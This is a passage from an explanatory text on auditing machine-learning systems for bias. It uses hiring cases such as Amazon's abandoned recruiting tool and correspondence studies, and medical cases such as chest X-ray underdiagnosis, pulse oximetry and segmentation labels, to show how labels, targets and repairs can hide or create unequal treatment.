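The employer might reply that the records leave something out. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) note in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* that researchers have far less information than employers do, so people who look alike in the data may have looked different to whoever made the decision.

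A reviewer can work out how large such an omission would have to be to explain the remaining gap. Suppose strong applicants with a certain certificate had a 60% chance of selection and those without it had 30%. The certificate would explain the gap only if two-thirds of the strong applicants in group A had it and one-third of those in group B did. The reviewer can then read a sample of the applications and count how many strong applicants in each group had the certificate.

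The comparison can also hide discrimination, because the qualifications themselves may reflect it. Rieke and Bogen describe a business that rewards men but punishes women for acting ambitiously. If "strong" in the table means a good rating from such a business, many capable women will be in the "weaker" row, and the calculation will attribute their rejection to their qualifications.

It helps to ask the employer how it measured the quality it cites as a reason for rejecting applicants. In response to the concern that some overseas doctors lacked sufficient English, Lowry and Macpherson argue that everyone who applied to St George's on the standard form would have had a good command of the language, and that rejecting people with foreign names is an inefficient way to exclude poor English speakers. A school or employer that needs good English can test for it.

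### Features that reveal a protected attribute

To find out whether the records reveal an applicant's sex, for example, the reviewer trains a second model to predict sex from the features the hiring model receives, then tests it on applications held back from training. The closer the second model's AUROC is to 1, the more the features reveal. Removing features one at a time, or in groups, shows which ones reveal the most.

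At St George's, the revealing features were surname and birthplace. Other such features are harder to guess. Rieke and Bogen mention a résumé-screening company whose model treated the name "Jared" and playing high-school lacrosse as strong signs of success.

A high AUROC shows that the hiring model could infer an applicant's sex, but not that it does so or that a feature that predicts sex is improper. For example, a professional licence might be more common among women and legally required for the job. A low AUROC is only weak evidence that the model can't infer sex, since a more powerful model might detect a combination of features that the reviewer's model missed. The reviewer can learn more by also checking whether, among equally qualified people, the hiring score falls as the predicted probability of being a woman rises.

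Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool is the best-known example of this problem, though the public evidence is much thinner than for St George's. It comes mainly from five unnamed people who spoke to Reuters. They said that a team had been building the tool since 2014 and that it gave applicants between one and five stars (Dastin, 2018, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*). The team trained 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, to recognise about 50,000 terms from past résumés. The résumés covered ten years, and most came from men.

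The sources said Amazon had realised by 2015 that the tool was not rating applicants for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. It penalised résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and marked down graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon edited the models to treat those terms neutrally, but this did not guarantee that they wouldn't discriminate in other ways. One source said the tool favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés.

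The sources also said that the tool often recommended unqualified people and that its results were almost random, so gender bias was not the only reason Amazon ended the project. They said the company disbanded the team by early 2017, and that recruiters had looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. It declined to comment on the technical problems.

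Dastin's report doesn't establish that a model learned from sexist hiring decisions, though people often cite this case as proof. It gives no figure for the size of the penalty and doesn't specify which outcome the models learned to predict. The recruiters may have treated women unfairly, which would be label bias, or the résumés may have included too few women for the models to learn from. An auditor with the training data could have investigated both possibilities.

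### Changing one signal

Collier's test at St George's was an early, informal counterfactual test. A reviewer who can query a hiring model does the same thing systematically, changing only one signal at a time. If *s(x)* is an applicant's score and *x′* is the same application with the signal changed, the effect is

$$\Delta(x) = s(x) - s(x')$$

A small effect can still matter if it changes whether the applicant gets an interview. Auditors also run such tests on language models, whose training data they usually can't see.

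*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) applied the method to two models that stood in for applicant tracking systems, the software employers use to sort applications. One model used US census records, with an income above $50,000 standing in for advancing to the next stage. The other used criminal justice records, with a low risk of reoffending as the favourable outcome. Both models' inputs included protected attributes. Barach set those attributes to the values of an advantaged group, scored everyone again and flagged each decision that changed.

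In the census data, the impact ratio for sex was 0.078, meaning women advanced about 8% as often as men. Reversing all the flagged decisions raised it to 0.449. The ratio for race rose from 0.386 to 0.582, and in the criminal justice data it rose from 0.645 to 0.703. All three stayed below 0.8, the level US regulators use as a rule of thumb. Barach attributes the remaining gap to "proxy leakage" through features classed as merit, such as education and working hours. The test can't determine how much of that gap is fair.

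Barach's figures also imply that the improvement came mostly from rejecting people who had advanced. About 8% of the census decisions changed: 0.9% of all decisions went from rejection to advance, and 7.1% went from advance to rejection. Together, these changes would cut the share of people who advance from 12.8% to about 6.6%. The rate for men would fall from roughly 18% to 8%, while the rate for women would rise from 1.4% to less than 4%. An auditor who reported only the higher impact ratio would miss the overall drop in the share of people who advance.

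The method helps reviewers decide which cases to read first. Reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest effects found 55% of the people who would have advanced if not for their protected attributes, compared with 6% when reviewers picked cases by group membership. But the evidence comes from only two datasets, neither of which contains job applications, and Barach trained the models. A commercial product that doesn't take sex or race as an input might behave quite differently.

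A hiring model can also pass an impact ratio test while still responding to a protected attribute. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, most of whom work at the staffing company ManpowerGroup, tested a model that ranks résumés by how closely their text matches a job description (*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, 2026). They used five jobs, 100 synthetic candidates and nine versions of each candidate altered to signal characteristics such as sex, age or disability. Their version of the impact ratio measures how many of the top ten candidates keep their places after the change.

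All nine versions passed that test, but one moved candidates by more than five places on average. This is possible because a candidate who drops from 60th to 70th place misses the shortlist either way. With a longer shortlist or stronger applicants, the same movement might keep some people from getting interviews. Three other warnings concerned the quality of the ranking, but one was for the unaltered résumés, so they are not clear evidence of bias. Yashwant and colleagues offer these results as a worked example, not as findings about a product in use.

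A counterfactual test shows how a model responds to the signal the reviewer changed. Even if replacing a woman's name with a man's doesn't change the score, the model may still penalise her for her college. The test also can't identify the cause of any change in the score.

### Testing employers with fictitious applications

Researchers can run the same test on employers with a correspondence study. They send out matched fictitious applications that differ in a signal such as the name, then count the replies. Because the researchers assign the signal at random, differences in qualifications can't explain a gap in replies.

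Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago for jobs in sales, administrative support, clerical work and customer service. They adapted real résumés, chose distinctively white or African-American names from Massachusetts birth records, and asked people in Chicago which race they associated with each name. They usually sent each employer four résumés, two stronger and two weaker, and gave one résumé in each pair an African-American-sounding name.

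Applicants with white-sounding names needed to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, while those with African-American-sounding names needed to send about 15. A white-sounding name raised the callback rate as much as eight more years of experience did. Stronger résumés brought nearly 30% more callbacks for white-sounding names but helped less for African-American-sounding ones. If employers were worried only about missing skills, better credentials should have narrowed the gap.

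Names can also suggest social class, so Bertrand and Mullainathan checked whether callbacks were related to the education of mothers who had given their children each name. They found little relationship. Their study measures the effect of a name on the first reply, not on job offers or pay.

For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US employers. Distinctively Black names reduced the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points on average. The gap in the earlier study was about 3.3 points (one callback in 10 against one in 15), but the jobs and methods differed, so the two figures don't show that discrimination has declined.

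Variation between employers matters more to an auditor than the average, because an average for the whole labour market can't establish what happened at one company. The racial gap in reply rates had a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points across companies, so an employer one standard deviation above the average had a gap of about 4 points, and one the same distance below had almost none. Men and women received replies at similar rates overall, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

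Testing a single company is hard because chance has a large effect on the results. Kline and colleagues sent about 770 applications per employer. If a fifth of them had received a reply, a simple comparison of two equal groups would have a standard error of nearly 3 percentage points, which is larger than the average racial gap. The results also reflect how an employer behaves today, while its training data may be ten years old.

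These studies partly answer the objection about qualifications. They show that some employers treat equally qualified people differently, so a reviewer can't assume that merit explains all of a gap in hiring records. But the studies can't establish how qualified a particular employer's real applicants were, and a gap can come from both discrimination and differences in qualifications.

### Why equal hiring rates can hide bias

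A common remedy for biased records is to remove some of them until each group has the same hiring rate, then train the model on the rest. In *The Illusion of Fairness*, Sariola, Button and colleagues (2025) tested this remedy using data from a correspondence study of age discrimination by Neumark, Burn and Button, who sent 40,208 résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 US cities. Employers called back 19% of the younger applicants, aged 29 to 31, and 14% of those aged 49 to 51 or 64 to 66. The résumés were comparable, so the rates should have been about equal without discrimination.

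Sariola and colleagues trained models to predict callbacks. They applied the common remedy by randomly deleting older applicants who had received no callback until both age groups had the same callback rate. In the full dataset, that would mean deleting about 6,300 of 21,945 people. This equalizes the rates but doesn't change the remaining labels, so older applicants whom employers rejected because of their age still count as unsuitable, and younger ones who benefited from their age still count as suitable.

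To measure the effect, the researchers shortlisted the 16% of applicants with the highest scores and compared false positive rates, treating everyone without a callback as unsuitable. They use an example to show how biased labels distort this measure. A model shortlists 30 of 100 younger applicants who got no callback and 20 of 100 older ones, a gap of 10 percentage points. Another 20 younger people got a callback only because of their age, and the model shortlisted 15 of them. Relabelling them as unsuitable raises the younger group's rate to 45 of 120, or 37.5%. Of the 100 older people without a callback, 20 should have had one, and the model shortlisted 15 of them. Relabelling them as suitable lowers the older group's rate to 5 of 80, or about 6%. With the corrected labels, the same model has a gap of 31 points.

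For the real data, Sariola and colleagues had to estimate which labels were wrong. They trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict callbacks from age and the other résumé details. For each applicant, they compared the predicted chance of a callback as a younger person and as an older person:

$$\hat{\tau}(x) = \hat{Y}(x, \text{younger}) - \hat{Y}(x, \text{older})$$

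They used these estimates to choose which labels to change. They turned some younger applicants' callbacks into rejections, and an equal number of older applicants' rejections into callbacks, until the rates matched. They could repair the training labels, the test labels or both. A positive gap in this table means the random forest favoured younger applicants.

| Training data | Test labels | Gap in false positive rates |
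|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Original | 0.038 |
| Equal callback rates by deletion | Original | −0.031 |
| Equal callback rates by deletion | Repaired | 0.042 |
| Repaired labels | Repaired | 0.017 |

The common remedy seemed to overcorrect the random forest, which slightly favoured older people when measured against the original labels. The same model still favoured younger people by 4.2 points when measured against the repaired labels. The gap for a neural network was 9.5 points, which is the source of the paper's headline disparity of about 10%. Repairing the training labels instead cut the random forest's gap to 1.7 points and lowered its AUROC by about one point.

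The error grew when the researchers removed additional older applicants who had received callbacks, which roughly doubled the discrimination in the data. The common remedy then produced a gap of −0.038 with the original labels and 0.133 with the repaired labels.

This is good evidence that equal hiring rates in the training data don't guarantee fair treatment, but weaker evidence for repairing the labels instead. The repaired labels are estimates, and Sariola and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how good any applicant was. Using the same procedure to repair the training and test labels also gives this remedy an advantage. Puzzlingly, the published algorithm changes the labels of rejected older applicants with the smallest estimated effect of age, although those with the largest effect seem more likely to have faced discrimination. It would be worth checking the code for this before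 reusing the method.

The method is also harder to justify for an employer's own records, where qualifications may differ between groups. In another test, Sariola and colleagues removed records until 90% of younger applicants but only 10% of older ones listed Spanish, a skill that made callbacks more likely. The neural network's gap after the common remedy was −0.11 with the original labels and 0.27 with the repaired ones. Because the repair made callback rates equal despite this difference in skills, some of the 0.27 may reflect Spanish rather than age discrimination. Before changing any labels in real hiring records, a reviewer has to decide how much of the gap in hiring rates the job's requirements justify.

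## How does a reviewer check medical records and images for unequal diagnosis?

Medical labels are easier to check than hiring labels. A hospital usually keeps its X-rays, so another doctor can read them again, but an employer can't find out how a rejected applicant would have done the job. A second reading still can't correct errors caused by a faulty instrument or find illness in people who never had an X-ray.

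### How a chest X-ray gets its label

A patient gets a chest X-ray only after seeing a doctor who orders one. A radiologist then reads the image and writes a report. In most large public datasets, including CheXpert, a program turns that report into labels.

Groups can fare differently at each step. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues note that poorer patients may have less contact with the health system, and cite evidence that doctors miss chronic obstructive pulmonary disease more often in Black patients than in white ones. Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) give other examples in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*: a poorly funded clinic may use a low-quality scanner, a hospital that mainly serves one community may have less experienced radiologists, and a labelling program may work worse on reports in some languages.

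These losses add up. Suppose 1,000 people in each of two groups have a lung disease that an X-ray can show.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Had an X-ray | 800 | 600 |
| Radiologist reported the disease | 720 | 480 |
| Program labelled the disease | 684 | 432 |

The dataset contains X-rays of 800 ill people from group A and 600 from group B, but it labels only 85.5% of those in group A and 72% of those in group B as ill. Experts who reread every image could find up to 116 missing cases in group A and 168 in group B. They couldn't find the 200 ill people in group A and 400 in group B who had no X-ray, who make up most of the missing cases in both groups.

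*Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* (Matsuo, Nishio and colleagues, 2026) describes how the public datasets were labelled. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) labelled its ChestX-ray14 images by searching reports for keywords, and later researchers found the labels noisy. Radiologists assigned about 27% of the labels in PadChest, a Spanish dataset, and a neural network assigned the rest. For VinDr-CXR, from Vietnam, three radiologists independently labelled each training image, and five agreed on the labels for each test image. MIMIC-CXR, from a Boston hospital, includes the full reports, so a reviewer can compare a label with what the radiologist wrote.

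A reviewer also needs to check the labelling programs. *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning* (Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker, 2022) notes that CheXpert's program reached an F1 score of only 0.76 for "no finding" against radiologists' annotations. As of 2021, according to Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, nobody had tested whether such programs worked equally well for every group.

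### When the instrument is at fault

A pulse oximeter estimates blood oxygen by shining light through a finger and measuring how much gets through. Skin pigment also absorbs light, and the device can overestimate oxygen in people with darker skin. *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding et al., 2020) compared oximeter readings with blood tests taken at nearly the same time. When the oximeter showed 92–96%, the blood test showed less than 88% in 11.7% of measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients.

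Suppose a hospital records patients as short of oxygen only when the oximeter shows less than 92%. It would record patients with low blood oxygen as fine if their reading was 92% or higher, and a second doctor who read the same chart would agree. Only blood tests would reveal the error. Correcting the labels wouldn't fully solve the problem if the model also receives the oximeter reading as an input, because the same reading corresponds to different oxygen levels, on average, in different groups. A reviewer should therefore ask which device produced each measurement and whether anyone has checked that device against a more direct measurement in every group.

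### Checking the dataset and its labels

A dataset should resemble the patients the model will serve. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used versions of CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR in which about 5% and 16% of images, respectively, came from Black patients. The type of care also matters. The hospital that supplied the ChestX-ray14 images admits only people with an illness that the NIH is studying. MIMIC-CXR draws heavily on emergency and intensive care, and portable machines took 60.5% of the images used in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026).

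The reviewer should compare the dataset with the local population as well as with the hospital's patients. If people from one group rarely reach the hospital, its records can match its patients and still underrepresent that group. Missing demographic details can also distort the comparison. The Boston hospital collected race and insurance details only for patients admitted to intensive care, so about 100,000 X-rays lack them, and any audit by race covers mainly the sicker patients.

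Independent experts check the labels by rereading a random sample from each group without seeing the original report or the patient's group. The sample has to include images labeled "healthy", because missed cases have that label. Hiding the group works better for some attributes than for others. Three radiologists in Yang and colleagues' study could often tell a patient's sex from an X-ray, but their guesses about race were barely better than chance.

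The sample also has to be large enough. If the original labels missed 10% of 200 ill patients in one group and 20% of 200 in another, the 10-point difference has a margin of error of about 7 points.

Experts who read the same image may overlook the same things, so the reviewer also looks for a more objective outcome, such as a biopsy result or a later diagnosis. These labels are selective, because doctors mostly order biopsies for people they already suspect are ill. Suppose the original reports missed 100 cancers in each group, and doctors later biopsied 60 of those patients in group A and 30 in group B. The biopsy records would show twice as many missed cancers in group A, although the reports missed the same number in both groups. Emergency admissions and deaths depend less on a doctor's suspicion, but they also reflect how well the patient was treated.

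The reviewer should also report errors for combined groups, such as Black women. If a model misses 30% of ill Black women and 10% of other ill women, and Black women are a tenth of all ill women, its miss rate for all ill women is only 12%. Combined groups are often small, which makes their miss rates hard to estimate precisely. With 40 ill patients and a true miss rate of 30%, the estimate has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

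### What the underdiagnosis studies found

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues started this line of research in 2021. They trained models on CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR, ChestX-ray14 and a combination of all three, which totalled 707,626 images. Women and younger patients had the highest underdiagnosis rates, except in ChestX-ray14. In MIMIC-CXR, the only one of the three for which they had data on race and insurance, the rates were also higher for Black and Hispanic patients and for those on Medicaid, US public insurance for people with low incomes. Hispanic women had a higher rate than white women.

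In ChestX-ray14, men and patients over 80 had the highest rates. This may be because the hospital selects its patients or because the sample was small. The test set included only 37 images of patients over 80 labeled "no finding".

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that the errors weren't just noise. Noise would make a model call more ill people healthy and more healthy people ill, but the groups with more errors of the first kind had fewer of the second. Bernhardt and colleagues reply that differences in how common illness is could produce the same pattern. Bayes' rule explains why:

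$$\frac{P(\text{healthy} \mid x)}{P(\text{ill} \mid x)} = \frac{P(x \mid \text{healthy})}{P(x \mid \text{ill})} \times \frac{P(\text{healthy})}{P(\text{ill})}$$

In CheXpert, 9% of images of Black women over 40 have a "no finding" label, compared with 21% for those under 40. Suppose one woman from each group has an X-ray whose appearance is five times as common among healthy people as among ill ones. Given those label rates, the chance of being healthy is about 33% for the older woman and 57% for the younger one. If the threshold is 50%, a model that can infer age from the image will classify only the younger woman as healthy. If both women are ill, the model has missed the younger woman's illness, even though all the labels were correct.

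Bernhardt and colleagues also object that the test labels came from the same source as the training labels, so testing against them could miss a bias the model copied from the training labels or make a fair model look biased. A reviewer who treats the measured gap as real has to assume that the test labels are mostly right. But then the training labels are mostly right too, and the model can't have learned underdiagnosis from them.

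This is a good argument against blaming the gap on doctors' past mistakes, but not for dismissing the gap. Bernhardt and colleagues accept that it may harm patients just as much whatever its cause, and they don't suggest that the models are fair. The cause matters mostly for choosing a remedy. Developers can reweight the training data or adjust the thresholds if illness is less common in one group, but they need new labels if the existing ones are wrong.

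Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues have reservations about setting a separate threshold for each combined group. Developers need enough patients in each group to set its threshold, and the hospital has to know which group each patient belongs to. Equalizing underdiagnosis may also cause more false alarms in some groups than in others.

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, tested how much of the gaps came from differences between the patients. When they resampled the test images to balance race, age and the frequency of disease, the gaps shrank but didn't disappear. Balancing can't correct wrong labels, so the remaining gaps could come from the labels, the model or both.

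### Comparing a model with radiologists

Yang and colleagues compared a model's diagnostic gaps between patient groups with those of human experts. They mainly studied CheXzero, which learned from pairs of X-rays and reports in MIMIC-CXR, without disease labels. To diagnose pneumonia, it checks whether an image more closely matches "The patient has pneumonia" or "The patient has no pneumonia". Training without labels avoids errors made by a labelling program, but the model can still learn from what radiologists left out of their reports.

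They tested it on five datasets:

| Dataset | Location | Images | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Boston, US | 357,167 | 61,927 |
| CheXpert | Stanford, US | 223,458 | 64,925 |
| ChestX-ray14 | Bethesda, US | 112,120 | 30,805 |
| PadChest | Alicante, Spain | 160,736 | 67,590 |
| VinDr-CXR | Hanoi, Vietnam | 5,323 | 5,323 |

The comparison with board-certified radiologists used 666 CheXpert images that experts had labelled directly, so the objection about labels from reports largely doesn't apply. CheXzero was about as accurate as three radiologists, or more accurate, with AUROCs of 0.917 for enlargement of the central part of the chest, 0.938 for fluid around the lungs and 0.919 for lung opacity. But for all three conditions, its underdiagnosis rates differed more by sex, age and race than the radiologists' did. The gap was especially large between white men and Black women. The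 researchers report a similar pattern on VinDr-CXR, which has no data on race.

The evidence on race is weaker than it looks. If the 666 images had the same demographic mix as the full dataset, only about 36 would come from Black patients and 17 from Black women, and fewer still would show a given condition. The researchers also averaged the three radiologists' results, which reduces chance differences that remain in a single model's results. The paper gives p-values as small as 10⁻²⁰⁶, but these probably come from comparing 1,000 random resamples of the same images, so they are little evidence of whether the result would hold for new patients.

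The larger datasets add some support. In MIMIC-CXR, CheXzero had higher underdiagnosis rates for women, Black patients and people aged 18 to 40, and the rates for Black women were higher still. Underdiagnosis rates for women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80 differed by about 20 percentage points. But these labels came from reports, so Bernhardt and colleagues' objections apply too.

In PadChest, Yang and colleagues examined 48 findings that the model could detect reasonably well. The gap between men and women exceeded 5 points for 31 of them, and the gap between the youngest adults and people over 80 exceeded 20 points for 45. The largest age gap was 100 points, for tracheostomy tubes, but only 163 images showed one. Missing a tube also differs from missing a disease, because a tube is a sign of treatment.

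Training without disease labels didn't reliably make CheXzero fairer. It had smaller gaps than a conventional model of similar accuracy on MIMIC-CXR, but generally larger ones on the other four datasets. Adding the patient's group to the text prompt, as in "The female patient has pneumonia", reduced the gaps for lung opacity and "no finding" but not for pneumonia.

### Does a model that encodes race use it?

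Yang and colleagues also tested whether CheXzero's internal representation of an X-ray reveals the patient's race, sex and age. They chose 480 MIMIC-CXR images, balanced across these traits, and trained a simple classifier on the representations. It identified women with an AUROC of 0.92, people aged 18 to 40 with 0.94, Black patients with 0.78 and Black women with 0.83. The three radiologists were much worse at identifying age and race. The researchers suggest that this encoding of demographic information might drive the underdiagnosis.

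Glocker and colleagues explain why showing that a model encodes race doesn't establish that it uses race to predict disease. A neural network turns an image into a list of numbers, and its last layer weights those numbers to predict disease. The encoding test replaces that layer with a new one trained to predict race, which can weight the numbers differently. For example, if a model predicts disease from the sum of two numbers, and race can be predicted from their difference, the disease score may carry no information about race.

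Another approach, proposed in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, is to compare many models and check whether those that encode an attribute more strongly also have larger gaps. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR with different tasks, methods and settings, and found that stronger encoding often went with larger gaps. The correlation between encoding and the gap was 0.82 for age in models predicting "no finding", 0.71 for race in models detecting fluid around the lungs, and 0.59 for sex in models detecting a collapsed lung. This is evidence that encoding contributes to the gap, although a training setting that increased both would produce the same correlation.

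Kim and colleagues tested use more directly by removing the information. They took finished models, subtracted the part of each representation that a linear formula could predict from an attribute, and retrained the last layer. If the model had relied on that part, its AUROC should fall. These are averages across six models and ten findings:

| Attribute | How well the models encode it (AUROC) | Fall in diagnostic AUROC after removal |
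|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or white) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The models encoded sex best but relied on it least. Removing race only reduced the AUROC gap between racial groups from 0.071 to 0.070. CheXzero, analysed separately because it had trained on the same dataset, also seemed to rely little on race. Removing race lowered its AUROC by 0.0013, while its AUROC differed by 0.059 between racial groups.

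This is strong evidence that encoding a trait doesn't prove a model uses it, but it doesn't show that the models ignore race. After the removal, a more flexible classifier could still identify sex with an AUROC of 0.97 and race with 0.91. AUROC can also miss the kind of use that matters most for underdiagnosis. If a model lowered every Black patient's disease score by the same amount, the ranking among Black patients wouldn't change, so their AUROC would stay the same. But more Black patients who are ill would fall below a shared threshold. An auditor who finds that a model encodes race therefore needs to examine its error rates at the threshold the hospital will use.

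### Experiments with flawed labels

Researchers can measure the effect of bad labels by starting with labels they trust and corrupting some of them. Stanley and colleagues did this with mammograms. Radiologists grade breast tissue from A (mostly fatty) to D (mostly dense), and the model had to separate low-density tissue (A and B) from high-density tissue (C and D). The researchers relabelled 30% of the patients with grade C as low-density, in one group at a time.

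The groups were makers of scanners, not kinds of people, but the model could tell them apart perfectly, much as models can often identify race from chest X-rays. The researchers set the threshold so that 10% of the low-density images in a separate validation set would count as dense. They then measured the share of truly dense images that the model found in the affected group:

| Group with corrupted labels | Share of all images | No corruption | Training labels corrupted | Training and validation labels corrupted |
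|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hologic | 89.0% | 0.915 | 0.898 | 0.518 |
| GE | 8.3% | 0.914 | 0.780 | 0.726 |
| Fujifilm | 2.7% | 0.923 | 0.750 | 0.728 |

The model trained on corrupted Hologic labels still worked well when the threshold was set using clean labels. When the threshold was set using corrupted validation labels, the model missed almost half of the dense images. After the relabelling, about 21% of the Hologic images labelled "low-density" are actually dense, so correctly flagging one counts as a false positive. If the model flags more than half of them, they alone exceed the 10% limit on false positives. The threshold therefore has to rise until the model misses many of them, along with other dense images that look similar.

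This suggests that a hospital that can relabel only some of its images should start with those it uses to set the threshold. That won't be enough for small groups, since corrupted training labels caused most of the performance loss for GE and Fujifilm. Stanley and colleagues also corrupted labels in a random third of the images, which the model couldn't distinguish from the rest. Corrupting the validation labels lowered the share of dense images the model found from about 0.91 to 0.83 in all three thirds, so comparing groups would not have revealed the problem.

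Labels can also be outlines. In segmentation, a model marks which points in a scan belong to a tumour or a bone, and the Dice score measures how well its outline overlaps with a reference:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

*TP* is the number of points inside both outlines, *FP* the number only in the model's, and *FN* the number only in the reference. The score runs from 0 to 1, and a difference of 0.01 is often called a point. If each outline contains 100 points and they share 90, the score is 180/200, or 0.9. If the structure were half the size and the number of errors stayed the same, the outlines would share 40 of 50 points and the score would be 0.8. The model can therefore score lower on a group with smaller organs even if it makes no more errors on them.

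Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025), in *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, used 1,506 breast MRI cases in which both an expert and a machine had outlined the tumour. They trained a model on the expert outlines, with equal numbers of patients in three age groups. Measured against the expert outlines, the model's average Dice score was 0.730 for patients aged 40 or under and 0.770 for the oldest group, a gap of 0.040. Measured against the machine outlines, the gap seemed 40% larger, at 0.056. When they trained a model on the machine outlines instead, the true gap widened to 0.066.

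Much of the gap seems to come from the tumours themselves. Tumours in younger patients were 66% larger on average and varied more in size. Giving each age group the same number of easy and hard cases left a gap of 0.036. Parikh and colleagues also replaced the expert outlines of the easiest cases with machine outlines, one age group at a time, and concluded that this had no meaningful effect. I'm cautious about that conclusion because the gap rose to 0.057 when they did this for older patients.

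Juni, Feragen and Parikh (2026), in *False Confidence*, found a different problem in MRI scans of the cervical spine (the neck). In the public dataset they used, experts had outlined the bones and discs in about 40% of the scans, and a model trained on those outlines had done the rest. They trained a new model on both kinds of outlines and ran it on 76 test scans. They scored the same results twice, once against expert outlines and once against outlines from a separate model trained only on expert outlines.

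| | Expert reference | Machine reference |
|---|---|---|
| Average Dice score | 0.897 | 0.973 |
| Gap between the best and worst age groups | 2.7 points | 0.6 points |
| Typical variation within a group (standard deviation) | 5.8 points | 1.4 points |
| Statistically significant differences, out of 63 tests | 0 | 11 |

The machine reference inflated the score by nearly 8 points because the two models had learned from some of the same expert outlines and made similar mistakes. It also made scores vary much less within each group, so a negligible age gap became statistically significant even though it was smaller than with the expert reference. All 11 significant results concerned age. An auditor should therefore report the size of a gap as well as its significance, and state who or what produced the reference labels. The expert reference doesn't prove the model is fair either, since only about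 20 of the 76 scans came from Black patients.

If a dataset has no expert outlines, the method in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* can help a reviewer decide which images to relabel first. The reviewer splits the data into parts, trains a model on all but one, and compares its predictions with the labels in the part left out. Repeating this for each part produces a list of points where a model's confident prediction differs from the label. The reviewer can then check whether one group has more of these differences, and whether that group's outlines tend to be too large or too small. A difference doesn't prove that the label is wrong, because the model may be making systematic errors.

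### Do repairs work at another hospital?

Developers can often reduce a gap between patient groups on data from the hospital where they trained the model. Yang and colleagues (2024) tested several methods, including giving more weight to small groups, concentrating on the group with the worst results, and penalising the model if its internal representation reveals the patient's group. Without these methods, models that detected an enlarged heart had miss rates about 20 percentage points apart for patients aged 18–40 and 80–100. The second and third methods could close that gap while keeping a similar AUROC. However, fairer models for "no finding" tended to have larger differences in calibration between groups.

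The researchers then took models trained on MIMIC-CXR and tested them on images from other hospitals. Models that were more accurate on MIMIC-CXR were also more accurate elsewhere, but fairer models were not consistently fairer elsewhere. Across 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute, the correlation between fairness on MIMIC-CXR and fairness elsewhere was negative in five and only weakly positive in three. In half of the combinations, then, choosing the fairest model on MIMIC-CXR was an unreliable way to get a fair model for other hospitals, or even counterproductive.

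One model trained on CheXpert had almost no gap between men and women in its underdiagnosis rate. Its gap on MIMIC-CXR was 3.2 points, because the rate rose by 3.9 points for women but only 0.8 for men. A hospital that buys a repaired model needs to measure the gaps again on its own patients.

Yang and colleagues found that when developers have no data from the new hospital, choosing the model that encodes the least about a patient's group works better on average than choosing the one with the smallest gap between groups on the original data. The method that penalises this encoding during training also produced the smallest average gaps at new hospitals. Kim and colleagues found that removing race from finished models doesn't help, but a penalty during training can change what the whole network learns.

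In *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025), Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues tried to improve the training data instead. They trained an image generator on MIMIC-CXR, then used each report to create synthetic X-rays for both sexes and four racial or ethnic groups. This gave the groups a similar mix of diseases. They kept 565,154 synthetic images after discarding those that didn't match the requested age, sex or race. They trained a diagnostic model on these images, then on real X-rays.

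Training on synthetic images as well as real ones reduced the underdiagnosis gap by 19.3% compared with real images alone, in tests on more than 137,000 X-rays from five institutions. Accuracy also improved, with the AUROC on ChestX-ray14 rising from 0.661 to 0.726. These improvements outside the original hospital are encouraging, but about four-fifths of the gap remained. The generator also learned from one hospital's images and reports, so if that hospital's radiologists tended to overlook an illness in one group, the synthetic data could repeat the omission.

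## What does a hiring model count as a good candidate?

A hiring model can favour the wrong people if the employer picks a poor target for it, even when the hiring records are complete and accurate. A target audit examines the employer's choice of target.

### The steps of a target audit

The auditor first describes good performance in terms that people who do the job would recognise. For a telephone support job, it might mean solving callers' problems correctly and staying patient with them. Writing this description before looking at the data helps, because otherwise it tends to match whatever the employer already records.

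The next step is to list the targets the employer could use, such as calls completed per hour, supervisors' ratings, or the share of callers who don't ring back about the same problem. The list should include measures the employer doesn't yet collect. Raghavan and colleagues point out that many companies lack comprehensive data on employee performance, so a developer may have to settle for a poor target.

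The auditor then asks how each target differs from the quality it is meant to measure, and whom that difference affects. Calls per hour, for example, favours people who get simple calls. If supervisors send the angriest callers to a few patient employees, those employees will look slow.

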